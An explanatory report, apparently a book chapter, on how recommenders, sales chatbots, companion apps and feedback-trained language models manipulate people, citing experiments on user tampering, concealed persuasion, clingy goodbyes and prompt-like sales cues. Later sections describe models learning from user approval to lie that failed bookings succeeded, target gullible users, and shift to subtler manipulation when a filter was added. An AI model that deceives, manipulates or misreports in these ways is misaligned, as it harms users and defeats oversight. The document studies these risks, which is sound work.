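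Ordinary learners almost always defected, as intended. But many cooperated once the researchers added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happens to cooperate collects more reward over several rounds, so it survives and gets copied, even though its own training counts only the current round's reward. A firm does something similar when it tests several myopic recommenders and keeps whichever retains the most users.

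Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will bring, failed the test in three of five runs even without selection and with no weight on future rewards. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last round, so cooperation tends to coincide with higher rewards. This can lead the method to overestimate the reward from cooperating now.

The proposed remedy was *context swapping*, which repeatedly moves learners between copies of the environment. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to the next learner in that copy. This largely solved the problem in the game, though under some settings learners still cooperated up to a fifth of the time.

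In a simulated news recommender, showing people an article always increased their interest in its topic, and people used the service more when the top article interested them more. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly good at predicting users' interests before it can benefit from changing them.

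The ordinary recommenders also changed their users, because the simulation made some change unavoidable. Myopic systems can do the same to real people. Suppose Ana clicks on 6 per cent of posts about running and 5 per cent of posts about gardening, and each post she sees slightly increases her interest in its subject. A myopic feed shows her running posts because she is more likely to click on them now. Soon she clicks on 8 per cent of them, and gardening is unlikely to catch up. The feed has changed her tastes without comparing possible futures, and might have got more clicks in the long run by increasing her interest in gardening instead. A system with a longer horizon can learn which change in her tastes would lead to the most clicks over time.

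### A simulated recommender that polarised its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) tested whether a recommender would learn the strategy Russell described. The paper calls this strategy *user tampering*, which means changing a user's opinions through recommendations as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement.

A system can change what people want without any record of their opinions. In one example, Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because he saw his friends in the photographs. The system has identical data on them, although Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. It can still learn which sequences of articles lead to more clicks without data on why either of them clicked.

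In the simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. There were five types of user, with these initial chances of clicking on a post:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
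| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Whenever a simulated left-wing or right-wing user saw a post from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Evans built in this polarisation, citing research in which exposure to opposing views on social media made real people more polarised. The simulation therefore tests whether a recommender will find and use such an effect if there is one, but it can't show that recommenders polarise people.

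The recommender, trained by Q-learning, did so for every type except the centrist. It showed left-wing users mostly left-wing and centrist posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their type. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, although they rarely clicked on them. It then switched to left-wing posts for the second half, when the users were much more likely to click on them. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with left and right swapped. It showed centrists, whose tastes it could not change, posts that suited them from the start. The recommender also used this strategy on four types of user that were not in its training.

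A rough calculation shows how this detour can increase total clicks. A strong left-wing user who sees only left-wing posts clicks on about 12 of the 30. Suppose that ten right-wing posts are enough to raise the chance of a click on each later post from 40 to 75 per cent. Those ten get one click and the remaining 20 get 15, for a total of 16. In a session of only 15 posts, the detour would reduce clicks from 6 to 4.75.

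In the simulation, the manipulative policy earned only slightly more reward than a crude policy that chose sources at random for the first ten posts, then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy even though an alternative was nearly as good. But the crude policy also polarised people a little, because it showed them some opposing posts by chance. A small advantage that a learning algorithm can detect among five types of user might also be undetectable in the noisier data of a real platform.

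Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender *exploits* user tampering if the same training, in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences, would have led it to make a different recommendation in at least one situation. Researchers can switch that effect off in a simulation, but not with real users.

They also doubt that rewarding a system for predicted clicks is an easy solution. If someone became interested in politics for her own reasons, a system that relied on an old model of her tastes would keep showing her very little political content.

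Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, followed up an earlier version of the study by simulating recommenders rewarded for deliberately moving users' political beliefs. Sparr did not aim to prove that this is happening, or even that it is possible with current methods. *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024) compared several recommendation algorithms on synthetic and real data. Some got more clicks by prompting users to choose things they had not initially favoured, so a higher click rate did not always mean that an algorithm had learned users' preferences more accurately. The training data also notably affected how manipulative the algorithms became, especially the more powerful ones.

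### Steering real people in the laboratory

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, showed that a similar approach can steer real people, at least in simple games. Training a system directly on people would have taken far too long, so they first trained a neural network to predict people's choices. They then let a reinforcement learner, which they call an *adversary*, practise on this network until it could steer the network's choices, and tested the trained adversary on new participants recruited online.

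In the first game, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to make people favour one square, the target, while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each. People chose the target 70 per cent of the time, rather than the 50 per cent that equal rewards might suggest. In simulations, the adversary put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to notice. For example, some simulated players went back to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing, so the adversary assigned a reward to the other square just after they had left it.

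The second game tested self-control. Participants had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and received no information about participants' responses. The 139 participants who got its sequences made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who got a random order. The adversary had moved more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to make errors.

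The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units of money and chose how much to invest with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 participants than a partner that made random repayments. The researchers used the same method to train another adversary to make the two players' earnings as equal as possible, and it narrowed the gap between them.

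The adversary needed a good model of the player it was trying to influence. In simulations of the first game, an adversary trained on human data got a standard learning algorithm to choose the target option only 55 per cent of the time. An adversary trained against that algorithm got simulated humans to choose it 58 per cent of the time. Platforms can build such models of their users from their logs.

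These results are good evidence that software can learn to steer people through a series of choices without telling them anything false. They are weaker evidence for Russell's claim, because the adversary changed what people did during a short game, and the experiments did not test whether it changed what they wanted. Participants also had little reason to care which square they picked, and the adversary controlled every reward, whereas a feed has to compete with everything else in a person's life.

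A newer paper, *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), analyses the first two kinds of game with much smaller models that are easier to interpret. It reports that adversaries change the patterns that people's choices settle into over time. People's behaviour beforehand partly predicted how susceptible they were (a correlation of −0.60), and 36 per cent resisted. The paper proposes that auditors fit such models to a platform's behavioural logs and look for unusual drift. The method is promising, but auditors would first need access to the logs.

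### Long-horizon training on real platforms

Several large platforms have trained recommenders to take account of users' later responses as well as their immediate ones, though there seems to be no public count of how many do. The period they optimise over is often short, such as a single session. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a test on 40 million users of a video service. It compared a reinforcement learning system trained to maximise engagement over the whole session with one that optimised only for the immediate response. People using the first system watched 8.85 per cent more videos, and the number of videos watched for at least ten seconds was 15.81 per cent higher.

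Other systems take into account what users may do days later. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test at Pinterest, with about 12 million users in each group, of a ranking system that also modelled whether people would return within seven days to images they had saved. Clicks on those return visits rose by about 1 to 1.4 per cent. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has used reinforcement learning to increase the long-term value of relationships between viewers and the creators they watch. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that weekly retention rose by 0.021 per cent in a test on a fifth of the company's users in late 2024. The company considers that increase highly significant at its scale.

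The name of a training method doesn't show whether a system is myopic. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in a recommender tested on feeds with 400 million daily users, but engineers can also use reinforcement learning to maximise immediate responses. In Pinterest's system, today's recommendation can change a user's habit and so affect next week's visit, whatever method engineers used to train the system.

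The gains in retention are tiny compared with the gains within a session. *ConAlign* (2026), another Kuaishou study, calls retention notoriously difficult to improve and reports a rise of 0.069 per cent in daily users, which it attributes to recovering interests that earlier training had suppressed. Such small gains suggest that current systems can't easily make people come back more often. They don't rule out large changes in taste, since someone can keep spending an hour a day on an app and come to want very different things from it.

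### Changed tastes or newly discovered ones

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a large field experiment on a campaign by a major short-video platform to encourage users to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked videos of celebrities encouraging viewers to sleep higher for randomly chosen users. Those users' late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week, and their overall use rose by 2.18 per cent. Their use remained higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

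Luo and colleagues think the campaign uncovered tastes that people already had. The recommender had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether those users liked them, as with the hiking boots that Ana's shop never offered. The campaign supplied that data, and because the users responded well to the videos, the recommender went on to show them more.

The platform assigned the boost at random, so the experiment is strong evidence that the campaign caused the increase. Luo and colleagues' explanation for the increase is less certain. They use data on what the feed showed afterwards, how often people responded and which users changed most to argue that a recommender learning from users explains the results better than persuasion or novelty alone. But if the campaign had made some people like celebrities more, the recommender would also have learned to show them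 more celebrity videos, and their use would have stayed high too.

The wider evidence is mixed. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) cites some studies in which recommenders led individuals to explore more while concentrating overall demand on fewer items, and others in which people's choices narrowed over time. Research on news suggests that algorithms can increase polarisation, depending on the system's design and people's existing views. Many long-term studies of these effects are simulations, which have to assume how people change.

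Outsiders have particular trouble measuring preference shift because they can't see people's preferences or control the feed. Logs record clicks, which depend on what the feed offered. A platform could separate the recommender's effect from other causes of change by randomly assigning people to two recommenders for several months, then showing both groups the same selection of posts. If the groups chose differently, the recommenders would have changed something about the people as well as their feeds. The platform could also ask people whether they welcomed the change, since a feed that introduces someone to a hobby she comes to love also shifts her preferences. Proposals to penalise recommenders for shifting preferences depend on the same kind of measurement.

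## Chatbots instructed to sell

A video feed influences people by choosing what they see, but somebody else has usually made the videos. When Ana asks a shop's chatbot which headphones to buy, the same software picks the products and writes the description she reads. It can ask what was wrong with her last pair. If she says they fell out when she ran, it can present the pair the shop wants to sell as the solution. If she says the new pair is expensive, it can argue with her.

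A shop can get a chatbot to promote particular products without sales logs or extra training. A chatbot built on a language model follows written instructions that the customer doesn't see, so the shop only has to mark some products as sponsored and tell the model to steer people towards them. The instructions can state the objective without specifying tactics, because the model's training data include a great deal of human persuasion.

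The advertisement is also no longer separate from the answer. A shopper can scroll past a sponsored search result or block it with software, but she can't do either when the sales pitch is in how the chatbot describes every product, including those nobody paid to promote.

### The e-book experiments

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured the effect of instructing chatbots to sell in two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and chose one to receive after the study. The software marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would have about a 20 per cent chance of choosing a sponsored book.

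The shop had five versions. One was an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten. The others used a chatbot running on one of five leading language models of the time, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Whenever the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received the five books that best matched the request, one of them sponsored. In the placement version, it showed the sponsored book first but described all five neutrally. In the persuasion version, it was instructed to get the customer to choose the sponsored book. The labelled version used the same instructions, but the researchers put a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book and warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books. In the concealed version, the chatbot was instructed both to get the customer to choose the sponsored book and to hide what it was doing.

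| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping their book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, placement only | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, placement only | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Chatbot, persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

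Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference, and the gap between the first two rows could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade made a very large difference. Because sponsorship was random, the excess over 20 per cent estimates the uplift. By that estimate, the persuasive chatbot led roughly 41 people in every 100 to pick a sponsored book they would not otherwise have picked. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models.

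This is much larger than the 5 per cent by which the median Facebook campaign raised purchases, but the Facebook tests measured whether people bought something at all, whereas everyone in this experiment had to pick a book. It is presumably much easier to change which of five suitable books someone takes than to make them buy one.

The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias, and asked those who had to name the books they thought the system favoured. The accuracy score is the share of named books that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. In the persuasion version, only 22.3 per cent of people reported bias, but their guesses were 80.1 per cent accurate. With concealment, 14.6 per cent reported bias, and their guesses were 68.0 per cent accurate. So most people could have worked out which books the chatbot was promoting, but it didn't occur to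 them that it was promoting any.

Labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so they don't prove that labels are useless. The comparison is also between two experiments run about two weeks apart, and participants weren't randomly assigned between them. There is much stronger evidence that labels leave most of the effect in place, because even labelled persuasion worked about twice as well as placement. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't treat the chatbot's arguments as advertising. In some conversations, the model even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

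### Did people want the books?

After participants had chosen, the researchers offered each of them $1 instead of the book. Between 30.3 and 38.7 per cent kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, since people who had only given in to pressure should have readily taken the money.

But this also means that in every version, more than 60 per cent of participants gave up their book for a dollar, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. Most of them evidently cared little about the book they had chosen, and it isn't hard to change a choice that matters so little. (The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the books and paid participants the retail price instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.)

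The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the same choice again. In the persuasion versions, the share of people who kept their book fell by 5 percentage points from about 38 per cent, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along.

The experiment is better evidence that chatbots can steer customers than that steering harms them. The sponsored book was picked at random from the five best matches, so it should have suited the customer about as well as the others. Real sponsors aren't chosen at random, and a seller whose product would lose a fair comparison has more reason to pay for persuasion than one whose product would win, as when the seller of the useless knee supplement outbid the seller of the exercise course.

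### How the models persuaded

Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' tactics into six that promote a book and five that disparage one. Three newer language models then checked the descriptions in all 1,207 persuasive conversations for these tactics, and a tactic counted only if all three detected it.

The models used superlatives for almost every sponsored book and hardly any of the others. They were 65 percentage points more likely to connect a sponsored book to something the customer had said about their tastes, and 43 points more likely to make claims about its reception that couldn't be confirmed from the catalogue. Demonstrably false claims were rare, and 3 points more common for sponsored books. The models were 55 points more likely to give warnings and caveats about rival books, and 42 points more likely to describe them in a flat, perfunctory way. On average, the models wrote 67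 more words about a sponsored book than about a rival.

Tactics that disparaged rival books best predicted whether customers chose the sponsored one. Customers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose it when the model added caveats to every rival and never to the sponsored book than when it treated all books alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions of rivals and 12 for connecting the sponsored book to the customer's tastes. These are correlations, since the models chose their own tactics, and a customer with vague tastes might both attract more caveats and be easier to steer. If the tactics did influence customers' choices, checking the claims made about a sponsored product would miss much of that influence, because it would come from descriptions of rivals, which can be dull without being false.

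When told to conceal the persuasion, the models mostly stopped describing rival products flatly and appealed to the customer's tastes half as often. Differences in tactics and writing style statistically account for over 90 per cent of the drop from 61.2 to 40.7 per cent.

The experiment can't separate the benefit of tailoring from that of a good sales pitch, because every version of the chatbot that tried to persuade used what the customer had said. In the earlier experiment with GPT-4's political messages, tailoring added nothing on average. But these chatbots had to promote a random book, whereas a real advertiser would pay to reach the people most likely to accept its product.

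Each participant also made only one choice, which took about eleven minutes, and the researchers had asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere. Someone choosing a laptop would probably read reviews and compare prices. Over many purchases, a customer might learn to distrust the chatbot, or might trust it more because most of its advice was good.

### Steering people towards a bad choice

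A smaller experiment included options that were bad for the customer. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people invented scenarios about either shopping or emotional problems. In the shopping scenarios, participants helped an imaginary customer choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or an online clothes shop. One of the four options fitted the customer's needs and budget. Another showed signs of being an online scam, a third was over budget and had features the customer didn't need, and the fourth was cheap at first but required a subscription that eventually exceeded the customer's budget.

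Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. The chatbots all ran on GPT-4o and had the participant's personality scores. The neutral one was told to help, while the manipulative one was told to earn points. It got 100 points if the participant came to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one.

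In the shopping scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases after talking to the manipulative chatbot and 28.3 per cent after talking to the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8 per cent, still a large gap.) They switched to the best option in 5.3 per cent of cases with the manipulative chatbot and 31.7 per cent with the neutral one. For emotional problems, they switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases with the manipulative chatbot and 12.8 per cent with the neutral one.

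A third chatbot had the same hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics. It did no better: 59.6 per cent of people switched to a harmful option in the shopping scenarios. This fits the e-book results, in which models also produced effective tactics without being given any. A firm therefore needs no expertise in psychology to build a manipulative sales chatbot. Hanson and Kysar similarly argued that manufacturers could profit from consumers' biases without understanding them.

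In the shopping scenarios, 86.8 per cent of the people who had talked to the manipulative chatbot described it as helpful, and 13.2 per cent mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being prompted. The second figure was 28.9 per cent among people who had talked to the chatbot with the list of tactics. The list may therefore mainly have made the manipulation easier to spot.

The scenarios made participants easier to persuade. The products had no brand names, no real money was spent, and participants had little information beyond a short description and what the chatbot told them. Even after neutral advice, they switched to a harmful option in more than a quarter of cases, so their first preferences can't have been very firm. The study is good evidence that a model will argue for a bad product if told to, but the 61.4 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often real customers would buy one.

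### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

People may be less alert to selling when they ask a chatbot to plan meals or write a story than when they are shopping. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o that inferred each user's interests and personality from the conversation, picked a product related to the topic and worked it into the answer. They gave each of 179 people a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements, or advertisements marked by a "Sponsored" link at the bottom of the answer.

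About half of the people who got the labelled version did not notice the label, and hardly anyone clicked on it. Most people noticed that the answers mentioned products or brands, but fewer recognised these mentions as advertising. One participant saw that the chatbot had put Marvel, the comics company, into a story but thought the mention was relevant.

People rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. Trust ratings fell when the advertisements were labelled, and once the researchers brought up the advertising, many participants described the practice as manipulative or intrusive. So satisfaction scores, which companies often use to check a chatbot's quality, might not reveal the problem. But each group had only about 30 people, and the study didn't measure purchases.

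More people typed questions or complaints about the advertisements into the chat than clicked on the link. The link imitated the labels on search pages, but a notice given in the conversation might suit a chatbot better.

### Companion apps that discourage people from leaving

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots for friendship or romance. Most earn money from subscriptions, extras or advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how such apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations with each of six apps, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving.

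Five of the apps used what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation in an average of 37.4 per cent of the replies, from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others hinted at something the user would miss, or implied that the companion would suffer. Some of these replies are mild, and a human friend might well say "You're leaving already?" The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing service run by a public benefit corporation, gave no replies of these kinds, so they aren't an unavoidable result of using a language model.

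The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 people. Each talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average further time | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
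| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The hint of something more to say kept people in the conversation by making them curious, while several other tactics made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message, and in 75.4 per cent of them the participant repeated that they wanted to go. Many said so politely, as they would to a person.

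In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot was needy or coercive. The tactics would still look successful if they were measured by the number of messages people sent.

The audit can't show whether anyone told the companions to behave like this. Creators may have written clingy personalities for popular characters on these apps, and a model trained on user approval can also learn to manipulate users without being told to.

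### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI started showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The advertisements appear on the free and low-cost tiers. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) analyses the users of those tiers.

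One system writes ChatGPT's answer and another chooses the advertisement. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, the lists of numbers that Meta also uses to summarise its users, and searches for matching advertisements. It also uses a language model trained to read the chat and suggest candidate advertisements. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that the system interprets what the user wants over several messages and runs an auction. Advertisers can also set budgets and place bids through two outside companies, Magnite and PubMatic, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

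In October, OpenAI confirmed that it was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT is working on a reply, according to Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026). An illustration in OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows pictures of groceries on the screen while the chatbot generates an image.

When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it promised to label advertisements and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers. It also said that advertisements would not influence those answers and that it would not share conversations with advertisers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would stay free of advertising and that advertisers would not influence its answers. Google has placed advertisements in its AI search summaries since 2024. Meta announced in 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise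 the posts and advertisements they see on its other services.

If OpenAI keeps its promise, ChatGPT's advertising is closer to the placement versions of the e-book shop than to the persuasion version. That is an important safeguard, since nearly all of the effect in those experiments came from what the model wrote about the products. The advertising system still reads the conversation, so it could learn to show an offer just after someone has described a money problem or a sleepless night, even if the chatbot's answer is impartial. Outsiders can easily check that an advertisement is labelled, but they would need the company's instructions, training objectives and logs to confirm that the answer is independent. The promise also covers only OpenAI's own chatbot, and a shop that builds an assistant on another company's model can write its own sales instructions.

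### Selling to AI shoppers

Some customers now let software make part of the buying decision. According to an industry estimate cited by Salvi and colleagues, about 23 per cent of American consumers bought something with help from AI in December 2025. If Ana tells an AI agent to buy her some headphones, the seller has to influence the agent's choice, and Ana may never see the text that influenced it.

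Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, an audit from October 2026, measured how much such text is worth. They showed language models two closely matched products, added one sentence to the description of one of them, and asked which they would recommend to a customer. They then raised the price of the product with the extra sentence until the model chose it only half the time. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model chooses that product when it costs g per cent more than the other, then

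price-equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

For GPT-4o, the audit's reference model, the claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen a pair of headphones offset a price increase of 12.9 per cent, or about $17 on a $130 pair.

| Sentence added to the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Best-seller, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
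| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

In the last row, the rival product came with the same fact worded differently, that one buyer in ten returned it. A careful shopper should treat the two as equal, so a premium of 22.3 per cent is a clear mistake. The other sentences are harder to judge, because popularity and expert approval can be real evidence of quality. GPT-4o also took some account of relevance. A recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9 per cent on a coffee machine, while one from suitable experts was worth 21.6 per cent.

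Counting how often a sales claim leads a model to choose a product at equal prices can be misleading. When told that a product was running out of stock, GPT-4o chose it in 95 per cent of these trials, but stopped choosing it as soon as it cost slightly more. When told that nine in ten buyers kept the product, GPT-4o chose it in only 72 per cent of trials, but continued to choose it at much higher prices.

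The price-equivalent depends on the model's sensitivity to price as well as on the sentence. If a sentence adds *a* to a product's appeal and each 1 per cent increase in price subtracts *b*, the two products are equally appealing at a premium of *a/b* per cent. Even a weak sentence therefore has a high price-equivalent if price barely affects the model's choices. Amazon's small Nova Micro model kept choosing the product with the 10,000-customer claim at more than double the rival's price, but it also chose the more expensive of two identical products in 44 per cent of trials when the price difference was 10 per cent.

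Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials, but these covered only six pairings of headphones and six of coffee machines, and used one wording for most tactics. The models had to choose between two options and couldn't read reviews or visit other shops. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and the differences between models suggest that newer ones may not share its weaknesses.

Sellers can test their wording on a model as often as they like without annoying any customers. A sentence that works on a popular model may work for every shopper who uses that model. Buecheler and colleagues tried a simple version of this. They scored nine sentences on five pairs of headphones, picked the best one and measured it again in new trials. Its price-equivalent was 13.3 percentage points higher than the average of the nine.

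## Language models that learn manipulation from user approval

The sales chatbots in the e-book experiments steered people because they were instructed to. Other models also follow such instructions. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden business goal, and 12 of them used a customer's distress or money trouble to advance that goal. But a chatbot can also learn to manipulate people when it is instructed only to be helpful and its developer wants only satisfied users. This can happen if training rewards the model for users' approval, which is a proxy for having helped them.

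### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Developers usually pay people to judge a language model's replies, but ratings from users are free and arrive all the time. Training on them repeats a simple cycle:

1. The current model replies to many users.
2. Some users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. The developer adjusts the model so that replies like the approved ones become more likely and replies like the others less likely.
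4. The adjusted model replies to the next users.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he quit smoking last year and badly wants a cigarette. In 95 of 100 replies the model encourages him to hold out, and in the other five it says that one cigarette won't hurt. If people in his position approve of the second answer more often, the next version of the model gives it perhaps ten times in 100. That produces more approved examples to train on, so the share keeps growing. Random variation produces the manipulative reply and training on user approval makes it more common, so nobody has to write one or ask for one.

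*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed demonstration that language models can learn manipulation from user approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and rarely behaved badly in their tests. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

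| Setting | What the simulated users rated highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit | Tell a pharmacist with a gambling problem that her plan to sell medicine from work was "clever" |
| Bookings | Hearing that a booking had worked | Say that it had worked when the booking software had returned an error |
| Advice | Conversations after which they had tried something risky | Leave out the dangers, so that more users tried it |
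| Politics | Agreement | Endorse the user's opinion, however extreme |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed it too. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the model didn't need a long-term strategy. A traveller who can't see the error message approves of the false confirmation straight away and learns it was false at the hotel desk, long after giving the rating. Approval therefore has the same weakness as sales of the glossy products that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, because both are recorded before the faults appear.

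### How the model singled out 2 per cent of users

In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. For the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then added users who rated harmful encouragement poorly. The model received a short profile of each user, which described exploitable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else sound advice.

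Some invented ratings show why this pays.

| What the model does | Rating from exploitable users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone's harmful habits | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the exploitable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Being honest with every user would earn a model the highest average rating if it couldn't tell users apart, but when it can, it does best by treating them differently. Although the gain is only 0.1 points overall, training links each rating to the conversation it came from, so the model can learn to give encouragement after some cues and not after others.

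The model doesn't have to be certain that a user is exploitable. With these ratings, encouragement gains 5 points from an exploitable user and loses 6 from anyone else, so it raises the expected rating whenever the chance that the user is exploitable exceeds 6/11, or 55 per cent. Suppose 90 per cent of exploitable users say that only the chatbot understands them, and 1 per cent of other users do. Among 10,000 people, 200 of whom are exploitable, 180 exploitable users and 98 others will say this. Someone who says it is therefore 65 per cent likely to be exploitable, so encouragement raises the expected rating, and the 98 others get harmful advice by mistake.

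In follow-up tests with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the model could use an arbitrary cue to tell them apart. When the profiles differed only in favourite colour, it learned to exploit users who liked red and behave well with those who liked blue. When the profiles and opening messages were identical, it had to distinguish users during the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 per cent of those with other users.

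This kind of harm is easy to miss in averages and random samples. If a model mistreats only the 2 per cent of users who are exploitable, its average rating goes up, and someone who reads 100 random conversations will find two bad ones on average and has a 13 per cent chance of finding none.

### Filters, safety training and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about errors. The model instead learned a form of manipulation that is harder to recognise: it talked users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In therapy talk, the filter removed much of the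 blatant encouragement, but borderline conversations got through and the model still learned the behaviour from them.

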